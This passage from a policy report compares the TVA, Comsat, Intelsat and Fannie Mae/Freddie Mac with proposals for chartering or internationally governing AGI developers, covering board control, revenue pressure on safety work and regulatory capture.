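On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC adopted a rule that narrows what examiners can act on. Under the new definition, explained in OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a practice is unsafe or unsound only if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudence and has materially harmed the bank's finances, is likely to do so, or presents a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Examiners can issue a matter requiring attention if such harm "could reasonably be expected" or if the bank has broken a banking law. Examiners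 can still comment on lesser weaknesses, but the bank may ignore the advice. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

Supporters complained that examiners had made too many demands about paperwork and were making policy in private. Tarullo accepts that examiners sometimes overreach in this way, but calls the narrow focus on financial risk "badly misguided". The New York Attorney General and 15 other attorneys general objected to the proposed version in *Letter in Opposition to Proposed Rule on Unsafe or Unsound Practices* (2025). They argued that examiners would have to ignore serious threats until the damage was close. They also pointed out that the official whose 1966 definition guided Congress had spoken of a practice's "possible consequences",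 not its likely ones.

Silicon Valley Bank's failure can be used to argue both for and against concentrating supervision on material financial risks. The agencies cite the bank failures of 2023 as a reason to do so (Federal Register, 2026), and Silicon Valley Bank's examiners did spend too much time on its procedures and too little on its losses. But the vacant risk officer's post and the altered models were failures of procedure, and they were among the clearest warnings anyone had.

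The agencies made this change without a vote in Congress, and a future administration could loosen AI supervision just as easily. The standard would also suit AI badly. Most of what an examiner can check before a disaster is procedure, such as who can copy a model and whether the company ran the tests it promised. If poor security gave thieves a 5 per cent chance each year of stealing a dangerous model, theft would be possible but not likely, and an examiner bound by the OCC's definition could not call the security unsafe.

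## The Tennessee Valley Authority: a regional agency that became a power company

In May 1933, Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority, a corporation that, unlike a bank, had no shareholders seeking profits. It took over a dam and two nitrate plants that the government had started at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, during the First World War. The preamble to the TVA Act, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Privatizing the Tennessee Valley Authority*, lists navigation, flood control, reforestation, the proper use of poor farmland, agricultural and industrial development, and national defence, but does not mention electricity. *Information on Nonpower Programs*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, describes hydroelectric power as a secondary benefit of the other work.

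The act also directed the TVA to develop cheap fertiliser and let it sell surplus power. The President appointed three directors, with the Senate's consent, for nine-year terms. (The board now has nine members with five-year terms.) In 1935 Congress required the board to operate the dams primarily for navigation and flood control, and let it generate electricity as far as those uses allowed.

### From the river to the reactor

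The first directors disagreed about what the TVA was for. The chairman, Arthur Morgan, was an engineer and college president who hoped to plan the whole region's development, including its towns, forests and crafts. David Lilienthal, a lawyer who had regulated utilities in Wisconsin, ran the power programme. He wanted cheap public electricity to compete with private companies, while Morgan preferred to share the territory with them. In 1938 Morgan publicly accused the other two directors of dishonesty and then refused to give President Roosevelt his evidence, so Roosevelt removed him. A year later the TVA bought most of the private electricity business in Tennessee, and in 1941 Lilienthal became chairman.

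During the Second World War, the aluminium plants that supplied aircraft makers and the secret uranium works at Oak Ridge urgently needed electricity. By 1945 the TVA was the largest electricity supplier in the country. Demand from federal atomic plants kept growing after the war, but the river had few good dam sites left. Congress paid for a large coal plant in 1949, and by 1955 the TVA generated more electricity from coal than from water.

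President Eisenhower did not want to keep paying for power stations, and private utilities feared that the TVA would expand into their territory. The 1959 settlement, described in the Heritage Foundation's *Time for the Sun to Set on the Tennessee Valley Authority*, let the TVA borrow up to $750 million by selling bonds, in return for staying inside a fixed service area. Congress raised the debt limit several times, to $30 billion in 1979.

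Much of the borrowing paid for nuclear plants. From 1966 the TVA planned 17 reactors, expecting demand to keep growing as it had since the war. But fuel costs rose, and in January 1974 the TVA raised its rates by an average of 20 per cent, according to GAO. Growth in demand slowed sharply. The TVA cancelled eight of the reactors between 1982 and 1984, after spending billions of dollars on them. Seven of the 17 operate today. In *Prisoners of Myth* (1994), the political scientist Erwin Hargrove blamed leaders who kept following a formula of cheap power and steady growth after it had stopped working.

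By the 1990s the non-power programmes were a tiny part of the corporation. TVA reported power sales of about $5.7 billion for fiscal 1996 and appropriations of $106 million for fiscal 1997, less than 2 per cent as much. Congress then ended the appropriations, and a 1997 law has required TVA since fiscal 1999 to pay for its river and land work without any net federal spending. TVA's *Form 10-K* for fiscal 2025 reports electricity sales of $13.5 billion, virtually all of its revenue. TVA's dams supplied only 8 per cent of its power.

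### How revenue set the agenda

The 1959 law allowed the TVA to issue bonds for power plants and transmission lines, but not for forests or farm programmes. Managers could borrow $500 million for a power station and repay it from electricity bills, but they needed Congress to vote for it if they wanted $5 million to plant trees. The power programme could therefore grow whenever managers expected enough customers, while the rest of the TVA had to compete with other government spending for money from Congress.

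The end of appropriations made the imbalance worse. The TVA's main legal duty is to sell power at the lowest feasible rates, and each dollar it spent on land or recreation now made that slightly harder. In 1999 GAO found that the TVA's ten-year business plan had left out the cost of the programmes that Congress used to fund. The Muscle Shoals laboratory had developed many of the fertilisers that American farmers used, but the research earned the TVA little, and the TVA wound it down in the 1990s.

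The Congressional Research Service calls the TVA "now essentially a power generation company", although it adds that managing the river arguably remains the TVA's principal mission. The Economic Policy Institute's *If It Ain’t Broke, Don’t Fix It!* replies that the TVA still carries out most of its original functions and that power revenue sustains them. The TVA also changed partly because it finished some of its early work, including a 650-mile navigation channel completed by 1959.

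Flood control seems to have best survived the TVA's shift toward being a power company. The TVA must lower its reservoirs before the winter flood season and keep them low to leave room for floods, even when storing more water would generate more electricity. The law puts flood control ahead of power, and anyone can check the water level. Morgan's plans for better towns and land use had no such ranking or measure, and they mostly disappeared.

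### Selznick and the farm programme

The sociologist Philip Selznick found a different cause of drift while studying the TVA in 1942 and 1943. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), he called it co-optation, in which an organisation brings outside groups into its decisions to keep them from threatening it.

The TVA said that it worked through local institutions on democratic principle. In farming, this meant distributing its fertiliser through the state agricultural colleges, whose county agents worked closely with the Farm Bureau, a lobby that mainly represented better-off farmers. Selznick observed that the agents favoured those farmers over poor tenants, and that Black colleges had almost no part in the programme. The TVA's farm staff also sided with the colleges against federal agencies trying to help tenants and conserve soil, and persuaded the TVA to stop buying wide strips of land around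 its reservoirs for public use.

The TVA gained influential local defenders while private utilities were attacking its power programme. In effect, the agency gave up much of its social mission in farming to protect its electricity business.

Later scholars have mostly accepted Selznick's observations but disagreed about the cause. Nancy Grant's *TVA and Black Americans* (1990) documents the exclusion in much more detail. Richard Colignon's *Power Plays* (1997) argues that Selznick presented the result as something any organisation would do to survive, when it came from a struggle among particular people and could have ended differently. Harcourt Morgan, the third director, had been president of the University of Tennessee and ran the farm programme himself, so the colleges already had an ally on the board. Selznick's book is therefore stronger evidence about this one programme than about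 organisations in general.

### Two safety failures without shareholders

In 1985 the TVA shut down all five of its licensed reactors, three at Browns Ferry in March and two at Sequoyah in August. Browns Ferry had a long record of operating problems, including a serious fire in 1975 that started when a worker used a candle to look for air leaks. At Sequoyah, the TVA could not show that electrical safety equipment would keep working during an accident. Workers building a third plant, Watts Bar, reported thousands of concerns about its quality, and many said that managers punished people who spoke up.

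The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, kept the five closed until the TVA had changed its management and repaired the plants. The TVA's board created an inspector general that October. The first reactor restarted in 1988. Repairs to the last one, which restarted in 2007, cost about $1.8 billion.

On 22 December 2008, a wall holding back wet coal ash collapsed at the TVA's Kingston plant in Tennessee. About 5.4 million cubic yards of ash poured out, covering some 300 acres and wrecking three homes. Nobody died that night, but more than 200 clean-up workers or their families later sued the TVA's contractor over illnesses and deaths they blamed on the ash. The contractor settled in 2023. The clean-up cost about $1.2 billion.

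Engineers hired by the TVA traced the collapse to a weak layer of wet ash under a pile that the TVA had kept raising. The inspector general found that managers had received warnings about the pile's stability since the 1980s and had never applied the TVA's dam-safety programme to it. In 2012 a federal judge held the TVA liable because it had not followed its own policies.

Public ownership did not prevent either failure. The duty to keep rates low gave managers a reason to postpone costly repairs, much as a profit motive might have. But private utilities have had serious accidents too, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, so these two cases cannot show which kind of owner is safer. In a 2016 study of many more facilities, the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found that publicly owned ones broke clean-air and drinking-water laws more often than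 private ones, and that regulators were less likely to penalise the public ones.

Outside regulation seems to have mattered more than ownership. The nuclear commission could keep the TVA's reactors closed for years, and none of them had a meltdown. No federal rule specifically covered coal ash storage until 2015, and Tennessee's oversight did not prevent the collapse.

### The board after 2025

Roosevelt's removal of Morgan was an early sign of the President's power over the TVA. In August 2020 President Trump fired the chairman and another director over a plan to outsource technology jobs to foreign workers, and warned that he would fire more directors unless the TVA reversed the plan (S&P Global, 2020). The TVA reversed it. The outsourcing may well have been a bad idea, but the TVA Act directs the board to sell cheap power, not to carry out the President's employment policy.

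In March 2025 Tennessee's two Republican senators accused the TVA of delaying a small nuclear reactor and asked for "an interim CEO trusted by the president". Trump then fired a director, Michelle Moore, without giving a reason, and less than a week later the board promoted an insider, Don Moul, to chief executive (Mattise 2025, *America’s largest public utility just appointed a new CEO*). Within days Trump also fired the chairman, Joe Ritch, which left four directors, one short of a quorum. Camacho (2025), in *Trump kneecaps TVA board ahead of major policy decisions*, calls the firings "perfectly legal" but says they blocked any significant decision on policy or projects. A third director, Beth Geer, lost her seat in June. In 2026 the Supreme Court gave presidents similar firing power over agencies long considered independent.

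The TVA kept generating electricity, and in July 2025 the nuclear regulator accepted its application to build the small reactor. But the board had no quorum for about nine months, until four of Trump's nominees took office in January 2026, according to the American Public Power Association. Bose (2026) reports in *Blackburn Took Campaign Gifts From TVA Board Nominees While Backing Their Candidacies* that all four gave money to Marsha Blackburn, one of the two senators, or to other Republicans while the Senate was considering their nominations. The donations show how a seat on a public board can become part of party politics, though they do not prove a bargain.

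On 11 February the new board voted unanimously to keep burning coal at Kingston and a second plant, Cumberland, which the TVA had planned to close by 2028. According to the radio station WPLN, the board also removed renewable energy from its strategic plan and approved a sale of power to the Memphis data centre of xAI, an AI developer. The TVA's finance chief cited rising demand and said the coal decision met the legal duty of least-cost planning, the trade publication Utility Dive reported. Those are legitimate reasons, and demand was growing. But TVA (2026) also described the vote as "aligning with the Administration's energy dominance strategy", and earlier managers had argued that keeping the old plants would make power less reliable and more expensive. Politics probably affected the decision, though nobody can say how much.

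Obeying Trump did not protect the TVA's chief executive, Moul. Trump attacked the TVA again on the day of the coal vote, and in March he proposed capping its salaries at $500,000, which would have cut Moul's pay by about 90 per cent. Moul announced his retirement weeks later, according to ExchangeMonitor's *TVA CEO Moul to retire this summer* (2026). Under the TVA Act only the board can dismiss the chief executive, but the President could replace the board and threaten to cut the chief executive's salary.

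Revenue still shapes the TVA's agenda. DiGangi (2026), in *Data center power sales drive $220M increase in TVA’s net income*, attributes the agency's higher earnings to data centres, its newest large customers. In August the board adopted a long-term plan that could add 26 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity by 2040, largely to serve them. Barnes (2026), writing for an environmental group in *Years in the making, TVA’s long-term energy plan misses the mark*, complains that household customers had little influence on the plan. But the board also raised the rate that data centres pay, so it did not simply do what they wanted.

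### A developer with a safety mandate and a revenue stream

An AGI developer with a legal duty of safety would share the TVA's basic problem, because only part of its work would bring in money. Computing power used to test a model for dangerous behaviour cannot also serve paying customers, just as the TVA cannot generate power with water it has released to make room for a flood. In 2023 OpenAI promised a team working on controlling superhuman AI a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to that share.

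The pressure on an AGI developer would probably be stronger than on the TVA. The law protects the TVA from competitors inside its territory, and it has no investors to satisfy. A developer that spends six months on tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, and public ownership would not change that while rivals remained.

The history of flood control suggests that a charter should rank safety above sales and impose safety duties that outsiders can check. A duty to complete specified tests before using a model inside the company would be much easier to enforce than a duty to "develop AI for the benefit of humanity". Requiring a developer to devote a fixed share of its computing power to safety would be less reliable, because the developer could relabel ordinary product work as safety work.

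Safety work would also need a dedicated source of funding. Annual appropriations did not last at the TVA. A levy of 1 per cent on a developer with $20 billion in revenue would raise $200 million a year without a new vote each year, but whoever received it would gain from the developer's growth. Congress could reduce this conflict of interest by basing the levy on the cost of the work instead of on revenue.

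Selznick's findings apply to the outside directors in Jayapal's framework. A developer worried about its ten-year renewal could offer the union representative generous job guarantees in the hope of winning the union's support in Congress. The guarantees might be good for workers, but they could also discourage the representative from criticizing the developer on safety.

The President appoints every TVA director, so an AI developer with only one or two presidential appointees on its board would be less exposed to losing its quorum. A charter that gave such appointees a majority would also need a rule for when their seats are empty. A sensible default would keep existing safety limits in force and bar new releases until the board had a quorum, while leaving executives free to shut down a dangerous model.

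## Comsat: a private company created by Congress

Congress gave the President a much smaller role in the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, than in the TVA. Comsat was a profit-making company with private shareholders, and the President appointed three of its fifteen directors. Congress authorised it in 1962 to build a worldwide satellite network together with other countries. Two recent plans for governing AGI use Intelsat, the international body that grew out of Comsat, as a starting point or a comparison.

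### Neither AT&T nor the government

In the summer of 1960 AT&T, which ran most American telephone service and nearly all overseas calls, told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that it wanted to build its own international satellite system. Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill recount what followed in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). AT&T was working on satellites in medium orbits. These move across the sky, so a network needs many of them, along with expensive ground stations to track them. AT&T's system would mainly have served rich countries, where most of the telephone traffic was. The Kennedy administration wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did. A geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator, could serve those countries with simpler ground stations.

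Officials disagreed about who should own the system. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with foreign governments itself, and the Justice Department wanted it because a private owner might become a monopolist. The Defense Department preferred private ownership because it expected that to be quicker. According to Levin's *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites* (1965), AT&T wanted a venture open only to the international carriers, the companies that already handled overseas messages. Congress rejected both government ownership and a venture limited to the carriers, and let the carriers and the public share ownership of the company.

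A group of liberal senators fought the compromise. Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, who had long defended the TVA, had proposed a government-owned satellite corporation instead. He and his allies argued that taxpayers had paid for the rockets and much of the research, and that the bill would give the profits to AT&T. They filibustered until the Senate voted 63 to 27 on 14 August 1962 to end the debate, the first time it had cut off a filibuster since 1927. The bill then passed easily.

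The senators had a point about the research. Leonard Marks, one of the people Kennedy chose to set up the company, told the COMSAT History Project, an oral history from the 1980s, that the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the technology and turned it over "without any cost". But Comsat had to pay for its launches, and AT&T had spent its own money on Telstar, an experimental satellite. Giving away the technology also gave Congress leverage, because nobody could reach orbit without a government rocket and Comsat did not yet exist to object to the terms. AGI developers have mostly spent private money and are already in business, so Congress has less to offer them in exchange for accepting a charter.

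### How Congress divided control

The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* reserved half of Comsat's voting shares for carriers that the FCC had approved. Anyone else could buy the other half, but no outside shareholder could own more than 10 per cent of the company. The carriers as a group and the other shareholders as a group each elected six directors. No carrier could vote for more than three candidates, which stopped AT&T from filling all the carriers' seats.

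The President appointed the remaining three directors for three-year terms, with the Senate's consent. Each had one vote, like any other director. The act gave them no veto, no special access to information and no separate duty to the public. They could decide a vote if the carriers' six directors and the public shareholders' six disagreed.

The government had more power over Comsat through regulation than through the company's board. The FCC regulated Comsat's charges and had to ensure that customers shared in any savings from satellites. It also approved the system's technical design, the company's borrowing and any new shares, and it could order or forbid major new facilities. If the State Department advised that the national interest required a link to a particular country, the FCC had to begin proceedings to require one. Levin thought the complexity of this regulation was unprecedented.

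The act also made the company's mission enforceable by letting the Attorney General ask a court to stop any company policy that was inconsistent with the act's stated purposes. An AI charter could copy this term. Like the Federal Reserve banks' charters after 1927, the act had no expiry date, but Congress reserved the right to amend or repeal it at any time.

### The President's three directors

President Lyndon Johnson wanted the country's most prominent businessman, labour leader and educator on Comsat's board. He chose Frederic Donner, the head of General Motors; George Meany, the head of the main union federation; and Clark Kerr, the president of the University of California. Kerr resigned after one meeting because the dates clashed with those of his university's governing board.

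Later presidents took less trouble over their appointments to the board. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Jerome Breslow* (1984), the company's corporate secretary found from old shareholder documents that one seat was vacant by 1975. Donner retired in January 1977, leaving Meany as the only presidential director until March 1979. President Carter eventually appointed a campaign supporter and an old friend from Atlanta. According to the White House's *Nomination of E. Pendleton James To Be a Member of the Board* (1983), President Reagan's choices included James, who had run the White House personnel office until the previous August.

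Breslow thought that each of these directors had brought some useful skill, and that Meany had been especially effective because Comsat was "a highly political company". He also noted that the law set no standards for them. No study seems to have isolated their influence. Breslow said the board settled nearly everything by consensus, and the only policy dissent he could recall came from a company executive who opposed a joint venture with IBM. He gave no example of the three presidential directors deciding a vote. This is one employee's memory, and quiet influence would be hard to detect, but it suggests that the directors acted more as ordinary advisers than as guardians of the public interest.

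Government-approved directors can matter more when they have a specific duty. *The Corporate Governance of National Security* (Verstein, 2018) describes hundreds of companies where the government appoints former spies and military officers as directors who put security before profit and answer to no shareholders. An AI charter with public directors should therefore specify what those directors must protect, and should probably let them delay a release or report a concern to the regulator.

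The carriers' directors had a clearer effect at first. AT&T was Comsat's largest shareholder, its main customer and, through its undersea cables, its main competitor. AT&T used its standing to persuade European telephone authorities that Comsat was serious, which a new company could hardly have done alone. But Ted Westfall, a former director, told the COMSAT History Project there was "no question about it" that the carriers' seats were a conflict of interest. Joseph Charyk, Comsat's first president, recalled in another interview for the project that the carriers' directors abstained from discussing how Comsat should enter the domestic market. In 1969 Congress tied the carriers' seats to the size of their shareholding, and AT&T sold its shares in 1973. A similar conflict of interest would arise if an AI charter gave board seats to cloud companies, which supply developers, invest in them and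 compete with them.

### A finished mission

In April 1965 Comsat launched Early Bird, the first commercial communications satellite according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Satellite Corporation*. By then Comsat was working for Intelsat, which the United States and its allies had founded in 1964 to own the network. Comsat managed the system and represented the United States. Intelsat reached every inhabited continent in 1969, within seven years of the act and in time to broadcast the moon landing, so by this measure Comsat kept to its mission.

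The FCC was less successful at regulating Comsat's prices. It opened an investigation of the company's rates in 1965 but did not order a reduction until December 1975, after Intelsat had launched at least four generations of satellites. In 1966 the FCC also ruled that Comsat should normally sell only to other carriers, so a television network usually had to buy satellite time from a company such as AT&T, which added its own charge. The commission did not approve American domestic satellites until 1972, the year Canada launched its own.

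Comsat's success left it without much to do. Under a new agreement that took effect in 1973, Intelsat gradually took over management of its own system, finishing in 1979. Breslow said Comsat's leaders had expected this and also wanted businesses that earned higher returns than regulators allowed on the monopoly. The FCC feared the monopoly's customers would pay for these ventures, so it made Comsat put its domestic business in a separate subsidiary with its own officers.

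Comsat's ventures moved steadily further from the purposes of the 1962 act. It bought an environmental research firm, hoping to monitor pollution by satellite, but the plan produced little. Cochetti (2022), its former public relations director, recalls that in the early 1980s it was trying to raise $400 million, partly for satellite television and equipment manufacturing. It bought a basketball team, the Denver Nuggets, in 1989 and an ice hockey team in 1995. No Attorney General seems to have asked a court whether these ventures served "world peace and understanding", one of the act's purposes. An AGI developer with a price cap on its main product would have the same reason to expand into businesses whose prices are not capped.

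By then the monopoly was disappearing. In 1988 the first fibre-optic cable across the Atlantic opened and PanAmSat launched a private international satellite. During the 1990s Intelsat lost most ordinary telephone calls to cables. Lockheed Martin agreed to buy Comsat in 1998 but could not complete the purchase until Congress removed the ownership limits. The ORBIT Act did so in March 2000 and also pushed Intelsat to become a private company, which it did in 2001. Parts of the 1962 act, including the special rules on rates, lapsed on 17 March 2000, according to a note in *Title 47* of the U.S. Code. Lockheed completed the purchase that August and soon sold most of Comsat in pieces.

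Comsat's history provides useful evidence about a chartered company's mission and control, but very little evidence about safety. A failed satellite mainly hurt the company and its customers, so nobody had to weigh rapid growth against the risk of disaster for outsiders.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Hadshar and MacAskill, writing for Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of AGI, are more interested in Intelsat than in Comsat. They think Intelsat shows that governments can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic value. They claim that it is a better model for a joint AGI project than people usually recognise, but they do not claim that AGI needs such a project.

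Intelsat's first voting rules gave the United States control while leaving its allies some influence. Votes depended on expected use of the system, and the American share began at about 60 per cent and could not fall below 50.5. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed support from other members with at least 12.5 per cent of the votes, so the United States needed some European support. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent for certain matters, such as budgets and launches. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that share. The Europeans could delay a satellite but could not stop it if those three countries voted with the United States.

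The other attraction was speed. The founders signed the first agreement two years after the 1962 act, partly because there were few of them and partly because they left the permanent terms for later. The permanent terms capped the American vote at 40 per cent. The United States had accepted that bargain because it cared most about early choices, especially the type of satellite. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might refuse a similar bargain over AGI if it expected its lead to grow.

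MacAskill turned the idea into a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The United States and eight allies would found the project. Five of the nine already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are important to chip production. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to do the work. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, and countries that refused to stop their own frontier training would lose AI-related trade.

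The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and votes, so it could settle ordinary matters alone. A major decision, such as what values to train into a model or whether to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the nine founders. Any four founders could therefore block such a decision, but the other shareholders, with at most 48 per cent of the votes, could never outvote the United States.

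MacAskill tries to make these rules hold even if the United States wants to break them. Only half of the data centres would be in the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would encrypt each model and divide it among the founding countries, two-thirds of which would have to agree to unlock it. MacAskill presents this as unfinished work. He tentatively favours an international project but worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and the concentration of power.

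### Open Global Investment

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would rather use an ordinary company. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) imagines an "AGI Corp" whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. It could be a standard corporation or a Delaware public benefit corporation, with stronger internal oversight written into its charter, so it would not need a federal charter like those Jayapal and Warren proposed. The model also works with several competing companies, which is close to the present situation. The American government could still block unsafe products but would promise not to nationalise the company or tax it punitively.

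Bostrom argues that existing company law is quicker to use than a treaty and better tested. Private investment would also reduce the need for public money and give rich and powerful people abroad a financial reason to support the project rather than sabotage it. He claims that ownership would be more equal than under nationalisation, and measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's people. If they owned a national project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92.

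That comparison makes the model look better than it should, because it assumes that people would own AGI Corp in the same proportions as they own shares in general. Founders and early investors hold much of today's private AI companies. Control could also be much less equal than ownership, as in Bostrom's illustration, where some shares carry one vote and others a thousand.

The promise not to nationalise is harder to guarantee, because a later Congress could break it. Bostrom suggests keeping some data centres and even model weights (the files that contain a trained model) abroad, where Washington could not easily seize them. Another measure would let American data centres run only while enough foreign governments kept sending approval signals. These measures might reassure investors, but weights stored abroad would also be harder for the government to secure or delete if it found that a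 model was dangerous.

### One network or several rivals

Intelsat's members had free access to its inventions and technical data, which was one of their main reasons for joining. Sharing most satellite technology was fairly safe, but a thief who copies an AGI developer's weights has the finished product. Every additional country with full access would add staff and buildings that a spy could target. Splitting the encrypted weights would protect a stored model, but with current methods the project would still have to decrypt the weights to run the model. Forethought suggests giving full access only to a small group of founders and lists the spread of dangerous technology among the open questions.

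The comparison also fails at a more basic level because a communications network needs a partner at each end. Even a country with a large technical lead had to persuade others to build or accept ground stations, and a shared system was more useful to everyone than several separate ones. An AGI developer needs chips and machines from Taiwan and the Netherlands, but it can train and sell a model without a partner of this kind. Intelsat's Soviet rival also stayed small, while American AI developers already have strong Chinese competitors.

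In 1962 no company had a commercial satellite business to give up. Governments that wanted an Intelsat for AGI would have to make several rich companies stop their existing AGI work, or persuade them to become contractors. Bostrom doubts that contract work would appeal to them as much as running their own projects. MacAskill would offer them training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise afford, which might win them over but would also bring more powerful systems sooner. He accepts this in return for a lead large enough to let the project pause. But the pause depends on the ban on outside training, which governments could agree to without building AGI together.

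## Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: public mission and private shareholders

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, like Comsat, had private shareholders, a charter from Congress and a minority of directors chosen by the President. Investors believed the government would rescue the companies if they got into trouble, although no law guaranteed it. That belief let the companies borrow cheaply for decades, and the government did rescue them in September 2008.

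### What the two companies do

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from banks. They can keep a loan and collect the payments, or combine it with thousands of others and sell investors mortgage-backed securities, which are shares in the payments. For a fee, they guarantee that investors will get their money even if some borrowers stop paying.

Fannie Mae began in 1938 as a government corporation and moved to private ownership in 1968, which took its borrowing off the federal budget during the Vietnam War. Freddie Mac, chartered in 1970, first served savings institutions and gained outside shareholders in 1989. Both companies had a public mission to keep mortgage money flowing steadily across the country. From 1992 their charters also mentioned helping families on low and moderate incomes, even if this earned lower returns than their other business, but did not specify how much profit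 the directors should give up.

Each company's board had 18 seats, and the President appointed five of the directors. President George W. Bush stopped making these appointments in 2004, partly because they encouraged the belief that the government backed the companies.

The companies did innovate. Freddie Mac issued its first mortgage-backed securities in 1971, and in the 1990s both companies built software that let lenders assess a mortgage application in minutes.

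### How an expected rescue becomes profit

Suppose an ordinary lender can borrow at 5.4 per cent, while a chartered company pays 5 per cent because investors expect the government to rescue it. If the company borrows $100 billion to buy mortgages, it saves $400 million a year in interest. Competition forces it to pass $250 million of this on to homeowners through lower mortgage rates, and it keeps $150 million. It can raise its profit by borrowing more, without any vote in Congress. At $1 trillion, it saves $4 billion a year and keeps $1.5 billion.

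Suppose the company's shareholders have put in $25 billion, and it loses $60 billion when house prices fall. The shareholders lose their $25 billion, and the company's lenders should lose the other $35 billion. If the government repays the lenders, taxpayers bear that loss instead. Lenders who expect this have little reason to charge higher interest rates as the company takes more risk.

The real companies operated with similarly little capital. A 1992 law required them to hold capital equal to only 2.5 per cent of the mortgages they kept and 0.45 per cent of those they guaranteed. In *The GSE Implicit Subsidy and the Value of Government Ambiguity* (2005), the Federal Reserve economist Passmore calculated that without the implied government backing they would have needed capital equal to 8 to 10 per cent of their assets.

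Investors inferred a government guarantee from the companies' size and legal privileges. They kept believing in it even though the official documents for every security stated that the government did not back the security, and the Treasury Secretary told Congress the same in 2003.

### Who received the subsidy

In *Federal Subsidies for the Housing GSEs* (2001), Dan Crippen, then director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), estimated that government backing lowered the companies' borrowing rates by 0.41 percentage points and mortgage rates by 0.25 percentage points. Passmore found a much smaller benefit to homeowners, worth about $63 a year to a typical borrower.

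| | Crippen | Passmore |
|---|---|---|
| What the estimate covers | Borrowing and guarantees added in 2000 | All borrowing and guarantees, projected over 25 years |
| Total subsidy to the two companies | $10.6 billion | $149 billion |
| Share that reached homeowners | $6.7 billion (63 per cent) | $33 billion (22 per cent) |
| Share that the companies or their shareholders kept | $3.9 billion | $79 billion after tax |
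| Cut in mortgage rates | 0.25 percentage points | About 0.07 percentage points |

The totals differ mainly because they cover different periods. The disagreement about homeowners is more important. Both estimates compare "jumbo" loans, which were too large for the companies to buy, with loans they could buy. Passmore's estimate also adjusts for other differences between the two kinds of loan, which removes much of the apparent saving.

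Fannie Mae paid for several studies disputing such estimates. The companies argued that they lowered rates on all eligible mortgages, including those they did not buy, and that they received no subsidy because the government sent them no cheque. Crippen replied that other financial firms would gladly pay for the same privileges. Builder's *Faulty Equation* reports that housing and investment analysts attacked Passmore's assumptions too. His estimate is imprecise, since a tiny error in measured interest rates moves the result by billions, but most of his simulations put the shareholders' gain between $53 billion and $106 billion.

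The companies also largely controlled the size of the subsidy, because it grew with their borrowing. The Congressional Budget Office's *Updated Estimates of the Subsidies to the Housing GSEs* found that it rose by nearly 70 per cent between 2000 and 2003, to $23 billion a year. That total includes the subsidy to the Federal Home Loan Banks, a related group of chartered lenders.

### Influence over the regulator

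In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise the two companies. The companies paid for the agency, but unlike bank regulators, it needed Congress to approve its budget every year. The companies' lobbyists could therefore influence it through the committees that controlled its money. OFHEO could not put a failing company into receivership, and a detailed capital rule due in 1994 did not take effect until 2002.

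In 2003 Freddie Mac admitted that it had understated its past profits by about $5 billion to make its earnings look steadier. OFHEO had missed this. It then examined Fannie Mae much more aggressively, and in September 2004 it reported serious violations of accounting rules there too. Fannie Mae eventually reduced its past profits by $6.3 billion and paid a $400 million penalty. OFHEO alleged that managers had shifted expenses in 1998 to reach the exact profit that triggered their largest bonuses. Franklin Raines, the chief executive, lost his job but denied wrongdoing, and in 2012 a judge dismissed shareholders' fraud claims against him for lack of evidence.

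OFHEO's final report, in 2006, also described how Fannie Mae had fought the examination. Its lobbyists used their contacts in Congress to prompt an official investigation of OFHEO and get language into a spending bill that would have withheld part of OFHEO's budget until it had a new director. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up after the crash, found that the two companies spent more than $164 million on lobbying from 1999 to 2008. In 2006 Freddie Mac paid a record $3.8 million fine for illegal political fundraising.

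A Senate committee approved a bill in 2005 that would have created a stronger regulator and made the companies hold fewer mortgages. Freddie Mac secretly paid a consulting firm $2 million to campaign against it, and the full Senate never voted on it. The bill also stalled because the parties disagreed about limits on the companies' holdings and the White House thought the House's version was too weak. Congress created a stronger regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, on 30 July 2008, less than six weeks before the companies failed.

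OFHEO was slow, but by 2004 it was hardly deferring to the companies it regulated. The companies had more success influencing Congress, which controlled OFHEO's powers and budget. Even with honest and capable examiners, an agency supervising AI developers would have the same weakness if the developers could appeal to the committees that fund it.

### The rescue and the profit sweep

The law of July 2008 also allowed the Treasury to put money into the companies. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the expected cost at $25 billion, an average that included outcomes in which the Treasury spent nothing. On 6 September the new regulator placed both companies in conservatorship, taking control of them while they stayed in business. Lenders received everything they were owed, while shareholders kept their shares but lost all control and nearly all the value.

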